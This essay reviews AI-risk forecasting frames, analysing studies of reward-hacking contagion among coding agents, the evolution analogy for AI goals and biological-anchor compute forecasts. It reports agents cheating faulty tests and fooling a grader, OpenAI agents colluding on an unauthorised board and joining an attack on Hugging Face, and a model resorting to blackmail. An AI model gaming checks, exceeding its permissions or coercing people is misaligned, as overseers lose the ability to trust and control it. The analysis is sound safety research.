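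Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking with other kinds of cheating. Given three examples of one kind, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 per cent of its submissions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69 per cent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 per cent. Susceptibility seems to depend on both the model and the cheat, so neither study supports a single rate for AI agents in general.

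### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent. Cheating reached 34 per cent in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones. Simple contagion implies more cheating in random networks, but Vaid warns that the experiment had little power to detect a difference.

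Not all of this cheating spread from the planted agent. The 11 per cent who cheated were about 21 of the 191 other agents in each network. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 had not seen anyone cheat. Vaid ran a further experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, but none did when the record was empty. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater.

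Hu and colleagues derived a condition for cheating to grow as agents copy from one another. Suppose each agent sees k pieces of code that passed the tests, and a small fraction x of all such code is a cheat. The chance that an agent sees exactly one cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that such an agent cheats successfully, and let u be the probability that an agent who sees no cheats passes honestly. The fraction of cheats in the next round is about kxθ/u, so each round multiplies the fraction by:

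kθ/u

Cheating grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For example, let k be 5 and θ be 0.1. If agents can solve 80 per cent of the tasks honestly, the number is 0.63 and cheating dies out. If they can solve only 30 per cent, it is 1.67 and cheating grows. This agrees with what Hu and colleagues saw when they passed code along chains of agents. Honest work generally diluted the cheating across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks some chains kept cheating, or cheated more, after the original cheater had left.

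### Vaid's predictions

Vaid registered a prediction interval for each hypothesis before each experiment. The main article explains two of the predictions in words but does not report how many results fell inside the intervals, so it does not provide a forecasting score.

Vaid expected the group's acceptance of a cheat to be the main reason agents copied it. This was partly right. When the record also showed that an audit had later overturned the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that a cheat also gives agents a working method, which is useful whether or not the cheat was accepted.

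The theory also implied that an honest agent's warning would help least once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. The results matched this prediction. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

Cheating did not increase when the cheater recommended the method in the team chat (53 of 84 agents cheated, against 54 of 84 without the message). Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32 per cent). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 per cent against 32 per cent. In epidemic terms, the infection mostly stayed within one conversation. Training a model on cheating can alter its conduct more widely, because it changes the model's parameters.

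### A hundred research agents

Cheating spread quickly among AI agents at Google DeepMind, although no one had deliberately introduced it. DeepMind researchers published a case study of the incident in September 2026, which Clark summarises in issue 472 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*. The researchers had set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. After one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, the group got the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes.

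Only 14 per cent of the agents cheated, while 24 per cent refused and objected, and 62 per cent never noticed the cheating. It spread through the problems much faster than through the agents, and most of the agents who knew about it opposed it. Some who gave in did so after cheaters had repeatedly beaten them to a solution, so competition may have mattered as much as the cheaters' example. With one run and no comparison group, we can't separate the two effects.

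### Contagion or a common cause

If many guests fall ill after a wedding, they may have infected one another or eaten the same fish. Cases can rise quickly either way. Cheating among AI agents may likewise spread from one agent to another, or it may have a common cause, since agents often share a model, instructions and a task that they cannot complete honestly.

The question arose from a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during cybersecurity tests, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds evidence for both explanations. One agent gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue the attack. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined may have needed little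 persuasion.

The tasks the agents discussed on the board suggest a common cause. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies an epidemic model to such incidents. The simplest version multiplies the number of other sessions that receive a misbehaving agent's work by the probability that each adopts its strategy, which gives the average number of new cases from each case. Wu and colleagues caution that the agents' convergence on one board is not enough to distinguish hidden communication from shared inputs or independent discovery.

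An experiment can distinguish the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table compares Vaid's results with what we would expect if only one of them were true.

| What changed | Contagion alone | Common cause alone | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents saw one accepted cheat | More cheating | No change | 9% rose to 86% |
| Agents learned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, but saw no cheat | No change | More cheating | 4 of 68 without this, 30 of 68 with it |
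| Agents saw six honest teammates fail | No change | More cheating | 0% rose to 14% |

The first result rules out a common cause as the whole explanation, at least for that model, and the other two rule out contagion as the whole explanation. (In the second comparison, the agents without the sentence were also in teams while the others worked alone, so it is slightly less clean.) A better model would include both:

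dI/dt = (α + βI/N)S − γI

Here α is the rate at which agents start cheating without seeing anyone else do it. If cheating spread only by contagion, α would be zero, and if it came only from a common cause, β would be zero. For GPT-5.6 Luna, both were nonzero on most problems, though both were apparently close to zero on the second network problem.

I would give the contagion frame some credit here, but not much for foresight. Wu and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that agents might rarely invent a forbidden shortcut but readily follow one, and Vaid's November results are consistent with this. By then, however, several studies had already found agents copying one another's misconduct, so the forecast was not very risky, and it did not include a probability.

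A more demanding test, which Vaid proposes, is to delete rejected cheats from the shared record and see whether the spread stops. If contagion is the main cause, cheating should fall to about the rate among agents that work on the same problem and have never seen a cheat. If the main cause is the faulty test or the wording of the instructions, deleting the cheats should make little difference.

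## Evolution as a model of AI training

Researchers can test the contagion frame on AI agents that already exist. The comparison between evolution and AI training is harder to judge, because its best-known supporters use it to forecast systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devote a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to the comparison, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For".

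Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but it did not produce people who want above all to do so. People want ice cream, which did not exist when their tastes evolved, and many use contraception. Similarly, gradient descent can favour AI systems that act helpfully and honestly, but the resulting system may want something else that merely coincided with that behaviour during training. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains the worry that such goals could lead to dangerous behaviour in a new environment.

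*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used the analogy before the book did. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the paper calls that network a "mesa-optimiser". It illustrates the idea with evolution, which produced plants that only carry out fixed responses, but also human brains that make plans. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

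An existence proof shows only that something can happen. The claim that training for a goal *need not* produce a system that wants that goal is compatible with any result, so nobody can score it. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in their book and make a claim about outcomes. They call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Evolution is only one example of such a mismatch, so it gives their claim little support.

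### Three forecasts and their rivals

Three separate forecasts come from the analogy, and they can succeed or fail independently.

One is that AI systems will pursue correlates of the training signal, meaning things that accompanied high scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues gave an example in 2019. Suppose engineers train an agent to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Two objectives fit the training equally well:

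objective A = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

objective B = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The engineers then move the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red. An agent with objective B will navigate skilfully to the wrong object, and no one could have predicted this from its training scores.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the rival forecast that "you do get what you train for". Although Matthew Barnett wants people to stop relying on analogies, he and his coauthors compare training to upbringing. A person who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

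In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct as evidence for their side, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. These cases show that developers do not always get what they want, but it is less clear that they show a gap between the training signal and the system's goals. Post-training reinforces answers that people rate highly, and people often like flattery, so a flattering model may have learned exactly what training rewarded.

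Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means matching the training objective to what the developers intend, from inner alignment, which means matching the system's own objective to the training objective. The evolution analogy is about inner alignment. A model that cheats to pass its tests is more like a man who fathers hundreds of children by donating sperm. He does very well by the standard of natural selection, but in a way that no ancestor did.

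By December 2026 there is plenty of evidence that trained systems do things their developers did not want, including the cheating in Vaid's experiments. Both frames allow for this, and anyone who has watched employees chase a sales target could have forecast it without biology. To decide between the frames, researchers would have to count how often models follow the correlate rather than the signal when the two diverge, as in the blue-door maze. The six kinds of incident do not give that count. Barnett and colleagues call the behaviour rare and also dispute whether it is "alien" or all too human, which is a question for the person frame.

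The second forecast is that gradient descent will produce mesa-optimisers whose objectives differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues gave this as a conditional warning in 2019. They described the conditions that lead to mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood, and gave no date or probability.

In a 2023 online discussion, a sceptic made the rival forecast that gradient descent would favour shallow shortcuts over elaborate internal searches. The sceptic argued that gradient descent has to find a solution that runs in a short, fixed series of steps, whereas a mutation can lead to a brain that performs millions of steps in sequence, as long as the brain doesn't use too much energy. The sceptic therefore thought that researchers looking for mesa-optimisers were mostly looking in the wrong place. Another participant still considered search a sensible concern but expected to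 find it in the software around a model, not in its parameters.

This objection is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since they can take many more steps in sequence. But people can inspect a written search more easily than one hidden in the parameters.

The forecast remains undecided, partly because a model's behaviour, good or bad, cannot settle it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, and a network could likewise behave as if it had a goal without representing one. Researchers would have to find the search inside the network and identify its objective. Kraus notes that engineers cannot read a model's behaviour from its billions of parameters, despite progress in techniques for interpreting them. No one in these debates pointed to a large language model in which researchers had identified both the search and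 its objective.

The third forecast is the "sharp left turn", a term from Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects a team to eventually build an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so can threaten the whole world almost alone. Soares also expects the AI's alignment to prove shallow and fail at the same moment. This forecast, too, is modelled on human history. Evolution did not select people for rocket engineering, yet they reached the Moon, and they invented condoms even though they had become able to reason about spreading their genes.

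Soares also gives a reason for this claim that does not depend on evolution. A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, because false beliefs cause failures in all of them. Nothing comparable corrects a system's goals, because an AI with the wrong goal can still predict the world accurately.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made the rival forecasts that any rapid rise in AI capabilities would be less abrupt than humanity's and that alignment methods would mostly continue to work through it. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment would generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, explains that this might be so because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to create a super-plague but is firmly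 against creating one. An AI that learned this preference would have it before it learned how to make a plague. But Byrnes doubts that such preferences will always survive once an AI keeps finding new ideas and options.

Capabilities have risen quickly. In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Byrnes also pointed out that mathematics is unusual, because software can check a formal proof with certainty and an AI can use the result to learn whether it is right. Military strategy and law have no such check. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of the general ability that Soares has in mind.

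It also does not test the other half of the forecast, which would require giving the same conduct tests to models from before and after a jump in ability. When OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, they showed that capable systems can misbehave in a new setting, but not that an earlier alignment had broken down *because* their abilities grew. Soares gave no date or measurable threshold, so the sharp left turn cannot be counted as having happened or as overdue. Pope's forecasts have no deadline either.

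### Does the analogy predict anything else?

If the analogy had a good record on smaller questions, that would be a reason to trust it on these larger ones. In the 2023 discussion, the sceptic asked for examples other than doom, and complained that evolution did not even help to distinguish Adam from AdamW, two common versions of gradient descent. A defender answered with a list of general facts that hold in both domains. These are some of them:

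| Evolution | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| A species that adapts closely to one niche can do badly elsewhere | A model that fits its training data too closely can do badly on new data |
| Species in a new environment often lose structures that they no longer need | Networks that learn a second task often lose their skill at the first |
| A mutation rate can be too low or too high | The step size in gradient descent can be too small or too large |
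| Some chemical will poison almost any organism | Some specially altered input will fool almost any network |
| Bacteria that resist an antibiotic lose out to ordinary bacteria when the drug is absent | Networks trained to resist such inputs generally perform worse overall |

The sceptic replied that the defender had fitted these parallels afterwards. Engineers already knew every fact in the right-hand column, so the list is accommodation rather than prediction.

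The exchange about step size shows how much freedom the defender had in choosing comparisons. The sceptic objected that engineers usually reduce the step size as training goes on, and saw no counterpart in evolution. The defender answered that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so someone clever could have predicted the reduction. But another supporter had used the analogy to suggest increasing the step size or the mutation rate when a search gets stuck. If engineers had found that step sizes should rise during training, that suggestion would have served as the explanation. By Worrall's standard, old evidence counts only if nobody needed it to adjust the theory, and here the known result seems to have guided the choice of comparison.

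Some other rows do better. For example, "a species can be too specialised" needs little adjustment to become "a model can be too specialised". But a baseline forecaster who had taught students to pass exams might have expected the same thing.

The sceptic's main argument was that even a little knowledge of deep learning screens the analogy off. In terms of probability, direct knowledge screens off an analogy on some question if:

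Pr(outcome | direct knowledge and analogy) = Pr(outcome | direct knowledge)

For example, an engineer who has trained a network with ten step sizes knows which worked best. Learning that mutation rates also have an optimum should not change the engineer's forecast for the next run. The sceptic added that anyone who still wants an analogy should use the brain. The brain inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a system learns again from stored memories. The sceptic knew of no advance in deep learning that was inspired by evolution.

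Defenders replied that counting inventions favours the brain analogy, because researchers can publish designs based on the brain, whereas evolution suggests only general facts. They also argued that knowledge of deep learning may not yet be detailed enough to make the evolution analogy redundant. The analogy was originally meant to illustrate one point, that selecting heavily for success at something does not necessarily produce a creature that wants that thing.

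I find the second answer persuasive only for some questions, because screening off depends on what we already know about the outcome. The analogy with evolution adds nothing to what we know about step sizes, since engineers have measured them thousands of times. An analogy could still inform a forecast about the goals of a superhuman system, which nobody has measured, but it would be a poor guide because we also lack the direct knowledge that would correct its mistakes.

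Comparing forecasts made with and without the analogy would not require superhuman AI. Biologists who know nothing about deep learning could forecast results that engineers already have, such as whether step sizes should rise or fall. If the biologists given the analogy scored no better than those without it, the parallels in the table would look like hindsight.

### What corresponds to what

Much of the dispute is about which part of human history should correspond to AI training. The mappings below start from much the same facts about animals and people but lead to different forecasts.

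| Counterpart of training | Counterpart of the trained system | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Human beings and their desires | Goals drift far from the training objective as ability grows |
| Learning within one lifetime | An adult's values | Values stay close to what the training taught |
| Lifetime learning, with innate drives set by a designer | Adults whom the designer leaves alone | The system surprises its makers if they do not supervise it |
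| Natural selection, judged by numbers of descendants | The human species | The system succeeds by its makers' standard despite imperfect goals |
| Selective breeding | Dogs | Good conduct in familiar conditions, with doubt about very different ones |

There is a mathematical argument for the first mapping. Take a single trait and suppose that each offspring differs from its parent by a small random amount δ, which averages zero and has variance σ². Suppose also that an offspring's relative chance of surviving is 1 + sδf′, where f′ is the slope of fitness and s is the strength of selection. The average change among survivors is then the average of:

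δ × (1 + sδf′) = δ + sδ²f′

The first term averages zero and the second averages sσ²f′. So the population moves in the direction that increases fitness, by an amount proportional to the slope, much as gradient descent moves a parameter. This result depends on several simplifications, such as a fixed relation between genes and fitness. It also describes changes in genomes, which critics of the mapping say are not the right counterpart for a trained network.

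Pope, one of these critics, argues that lifetime learning is much faster than evolution. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Once humans had culture, they could also pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only 1 part in 10,000 was passed on, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as through genes.

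On this account, the human leap happened because nearly all learning had been going to waste during evolution, and culture suddenly made some of it available. AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They use most of their computing power to train one large network directly, rather than running billions of learning steps and then deleting the result. Pope concludes that evolution gives no reason to expect an abrupt leap in AI.

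The same mapping changes the forecast about goals. Ice cream no longer looks like a failure of training, because people learn to like it by eating it and finding it rewarding. Each person also learns from scratch in the environment of their own time, so Pope regards ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, rather than as the same people moved to a new environment. Barnett and colleagues add that a genome stores very little information compared with a brain and can only shape desires coarsely, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network.

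Pope accepted that AI capabilities could rise rapidly if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data. To argue that alignment would survive faster AI research, Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected none of the 88 pairs to conflict catastrophically. The argument is admirably specific, but all of these techniques already existed in 2023 and worked on models of that time, so they are weak evidence for forecasts about much stronger systems.

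In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) objected to Pope's standard of evidence, which excludes a past case if its mechanism is understood and does not directly apply to AI. Mowshowitz argued that sceptics do not propose this standard for other subjects. Mowshowitz also argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, that would have been reassuring about AI, so the actual history should be somewhat worrying.

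The logic of this is right, but the size of the effect depends on how likely the human leap was in any case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a probability of 0.3 to the idea that strong optimisation generally leads to sharp leaps, and that such a tendency would have made the human leap certain. If the leap had only a 0.1 chance without the tendency, observing it raises the reader's probability to:

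0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81

The probability stays at 0.3 if culture made the leap certain even without any general tendency, as Pope in effect believes. The disagreement is therefore largely about human prehistory. Pope's detailed mechanism for the leap is a good reason to lean towards the lower figure, but it hardly rules out the alternative.

Mowshowitz also thought that AI systems that gather their own training data would closely resemble humans passing on culture. If so, even Pope's explanation of the human leap allows for a similar leap in AI.

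Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but draws a less comforting conclusion. In Byrnes's story, a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. Ev gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. After testing the design in Africa, Ev leaves and comes back in 2025. People still have these drives, but now satisfy them with video games and ice cream. They also take drugs to suppress the hunger that Ev gave them.

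Here Ev corresponds to AI programmers and lifetime learning to AI training, so the objection about genomes no longer applies. The programmers should still expect surprises, though genes have little to do with why. People kept generating new ideas, retaining the ones that seemed right and building on them, which created a world that Ev had never tested. Byrnes thought in January 2025 that publicly available AI models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree. When they can, Byrnes expects them to change their own circumstances in the same way, probably more gradually than in a single training run.

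Ev's long absence matters a great deal to the forecast. Programmers can test a system before release and watch it afterwards, and the more closely they do so, the less the story applies. Byrnes accepts this but suspects people will find it hard to keep up. In this version, the forecast depends mainly on how much freedom developers give their systems, which outsiders can at least observe.

Even if we still treat natural selection as the counterpart of training, the outcome may be a success. Cannell (2023) points out in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans have reproduced more than 10,000 times as successfully as one would expect of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, we might find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out soon after they developed technology, but we do not. Cannell admits that this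 evidence is biased, because nobody would be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had died out in this way.

A reader replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, not large populations. A gene that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but makes every member of the species slightly less fertile, will spread even if the species eventually dies out. By this standard humans are doing badly, because many could have far more children and choose not to. Cannell answered that the exact standard does not matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one.

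Both sides describe the same history, but whether it counts as a hit or a miss for the analogy depends on the standard used. For AI, the equivalent standards are whether a system leaves people alive and prosperous, and whether it wants exactly what its developers trained it to want. Cannell's mapping supports optimism about the first even if the system fails the second. But the mapping relies on selection that continued throughout human history and could correct harmful changes, and developers might not be able to retrain a superhuman AI that resisted.

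Selective breeding is a more recent substitute for evolution in this analogy. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the conditions and the traits they reward, which no one does in natural evolution. Supporters of this comparison point to dogs, which have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and, in most breeds, seldom attack people unprovoked. Dogs became good companions in human homes. They never acquired a general wish to spread their genes, but their breeders didn't want that.

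This makes good conduct more likely in the situations that the developers thought to include, but gives less reason to expect it in others. Even a supporter of the comparison suggests that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners they liked better. Breeders could notice such tendencies if dogs became cleverer over many generations, so the forecast again depends on how gradually abilities rise. Gradient descent is also more precise than breeding, since breeders have to wait for useful variations to appear. And a model can represent an idea such as human welfare, which no dog's genome contains, though this doesn't guarantee that the model will care about it.

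On plausibility alone, lifetime learning and breeding seem closer than natural selection to how developers train language models, so evolution deserves less weight in a forecast about AI. The opposite forecast is still risky to rely on, because children and dogs have limited power, and we have seen little of how either would behave without that limit.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues make a more basic objection than a faulty mapping, arguing that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has consequences only for future superintelligent systems, because nobody can test it on the systems we have. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to anticipate language models, or how easily developers could make them act in a friendly way, and of explaining each new development after the fact.

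The book argues that that friendliness reveals little about what goes on inside the models, because developers trained them repeatedly until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we do not take the idea seriously without specific evidence.

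Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that an end point can be easier to forecast than the path to it. Nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the probability that it will survive for an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a quintillion. In the same way, a theory could correctly predict that superhuman AI would be fatal while predicting little about this year's chatbots.

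People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, but their confidence depends on results they can check. Physicists know an atom's half-life because they have watched many other atoms decay. People are confident that the best chess programs will beat them because such programs have already won countless games. Climate scientists can forecast 2100 without knowing next month's weather, but they also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070 that others can check along the way. We have no earlier superintelligences to observe, so the evolution frame needs some intermediate forecasts to justify comparable confidence.

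Soares anticipated the charge in 2022 and listed some results that would not count against the sharp left turn, such as models learning to answer moral questions well. He expected systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn. Barnett and colleagues report that language models did become far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This matches his forecast, so the good conduct of today's models is not a miss for Soares, but it is not much of a success either. If his frame implied a probability of 0.9 for this improvement and the rival frame implied 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, which barely favours the rival.

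Soares also said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those levels and only hoped to recognise them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would certainly convince him, but he noted that this would come too late to affect his priorities. So the forecast is falsifiable in principle, but not in a way that helps anyone who has to decide beforehand. Soares called it inconvenient that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late.

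*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more open to the charge, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat misconduct by current models as evidence. They write that the six kinds of misconduct look just like what their theory predicts. If an incident is more probable under their theory than under its rival, its absence must be less probable under their theory. Suppose the theory gives serious misconduct in some test a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.5. Misconduct then favours the theory by 1.6 to 1, and good conduct favours the rival by 2.5 to 1. Supporters who count the incidents as evidence therefore cannot also call current models too weak to be informative.

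Barnett and colleagues overreach in the other direction when they suggest that the theory most naturally implies we would already have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Systems too weak to succeed might have no reason to try, whatever their goals. The middle position in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* seems sensible. The paper accepts that a theory needs testable consequences for earlier systems, and treats the disagreement among those who expect catastrophe as a reason to be wary of very high probabilities, without dismissing the risk.

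How much researchers can test early depends on whether a sharp boundary separates systems that are safe to study from systems that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment has to work on the first try once AI crosses that boundary. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, rather like a large company. Kraus also finds the case for a sharp boundary unclear. If there is such a period, the evolution frame should yield predictions that can be tested during it.

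Before each new generation of models, supporters of both frames could predict how much the models' behavior will differ between situations similar to training and situations very unlike it. This difference should widen with each generation if goals drift from the training objective as abilities grow, and stay the same or shrink if people get what they train for. Anyone who considers these models too weak to test the evolution frame can say so in advance and accept the baseline probability as their forecast, however the models then behave.

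## Brains and evolution as measures of the computing power AI needs

Forecasters have also used brains and evolution to estimate when AI will match people, a question about quantities rather than goals. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second, and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 to predict the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

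Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought the computation needed to *train* a system was a better guide than the computation needed to run it. In her report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", which would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from 3 to 30 per cent a year. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. She measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP.

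### Six amounts of computation

Cotra used six biological comparisons to estimate how much computing power AI would need with the training methods of 2020. She weighted each comparison by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

| Comparison | What training has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
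| Brain-sized network, short tasks | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome, and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
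| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ in total. Cotra then made two adjustments that don't come from the biology of the brain. She multiplied the total by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more practice than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes of reading. She also reduced the probability of the smallest amounts of computation, because companies could already afford them and would presumably have built transformative AI if they were enough. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

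For the brain-sized networks, Cotra used a formula:

training computation = F × H × (1,700 × P⁰·⁸)

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of thinking. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the network is better than another. P is the number of parameters. The part in brackets is the number of such experiences the network needs, which Cotra extrapolated from smaller networks. She took F to be about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P to be about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the brain's number of synapses. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives:

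10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸

Her median for long tasks is about half this because she used ranges of values instead of single numbers.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. Natural selection needed at least a generation to favor one animal over another for learning better. If transformative AI has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, training it might likewise require feedback over months or years. But people can reward an action immediately if they expect it to turn out well, and a network that has learned short steps of reasoning may be able to combine them into long plans. In that case, training on short tasks could be enough.

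The evolution estimate is based on an average ancestor something like a nematode, a tiny worm. About 10²¹ of these worms, each performing 10⁴ operations per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, give 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra considered this close to an upper limit, since engineers should be able to search more efficiently than nature did. She acknowledged that the weights depended on intuitions, which vary between people.

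### From an amount to a date

Available computation grows when companies spend more and when chips become cheaper. Better algorithms also help, because they reduce the computation needed for a given result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, explains that researchers often combine the two as "effective compute", the physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If it grows at a constant rate, then:

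years needed = log₁₀(computation needed / computation available now) / log₁₀(growth factor per year)

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, she expected spending to double about every 2.5 years, the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount of computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. With her weights, these forecasts gave about an 8 per cent chance of enough computation being available by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Her overall median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

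These figures come from Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The study also replaced Cotra's growth inputs with forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, but kept her six comparisons and their weights. This moved the median date to about 2090. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low by July 2023.

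### The growth rate

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged in February 2026 that a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible, since most current forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. (Alexander counts five comparisons and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's report has six and 10⁴¹.) Transformative AI has not arrived, so strictly speaking the forecast is still open. The growth rates behind it can be checked now. Alexander compares them with Epoch AI's data as yearly multiples:

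| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.)

Alexander puts the gap to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of computing power, which is close to the gap between the largest models of 2020 and Cotra's figure for medium tasks. Closing it would take about 22 years at the expected rate of 3.6× a year (12 / log₁₀(3.6)), or about 12 years at the measured rate of 10.7× a year (12 / log₁₀(10.7)).

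Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, which is still earlier than Cotra's median because she expected growth to slow. Multiplied together, her inputs for the years after 2025 give growth of only 2.1 to 2.5 times a year. Five years of growth at 3.6 times a year cover about 2.8 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and the other 9.2 take another 24 to 28 years, which puts the date between 2049 and 2053.

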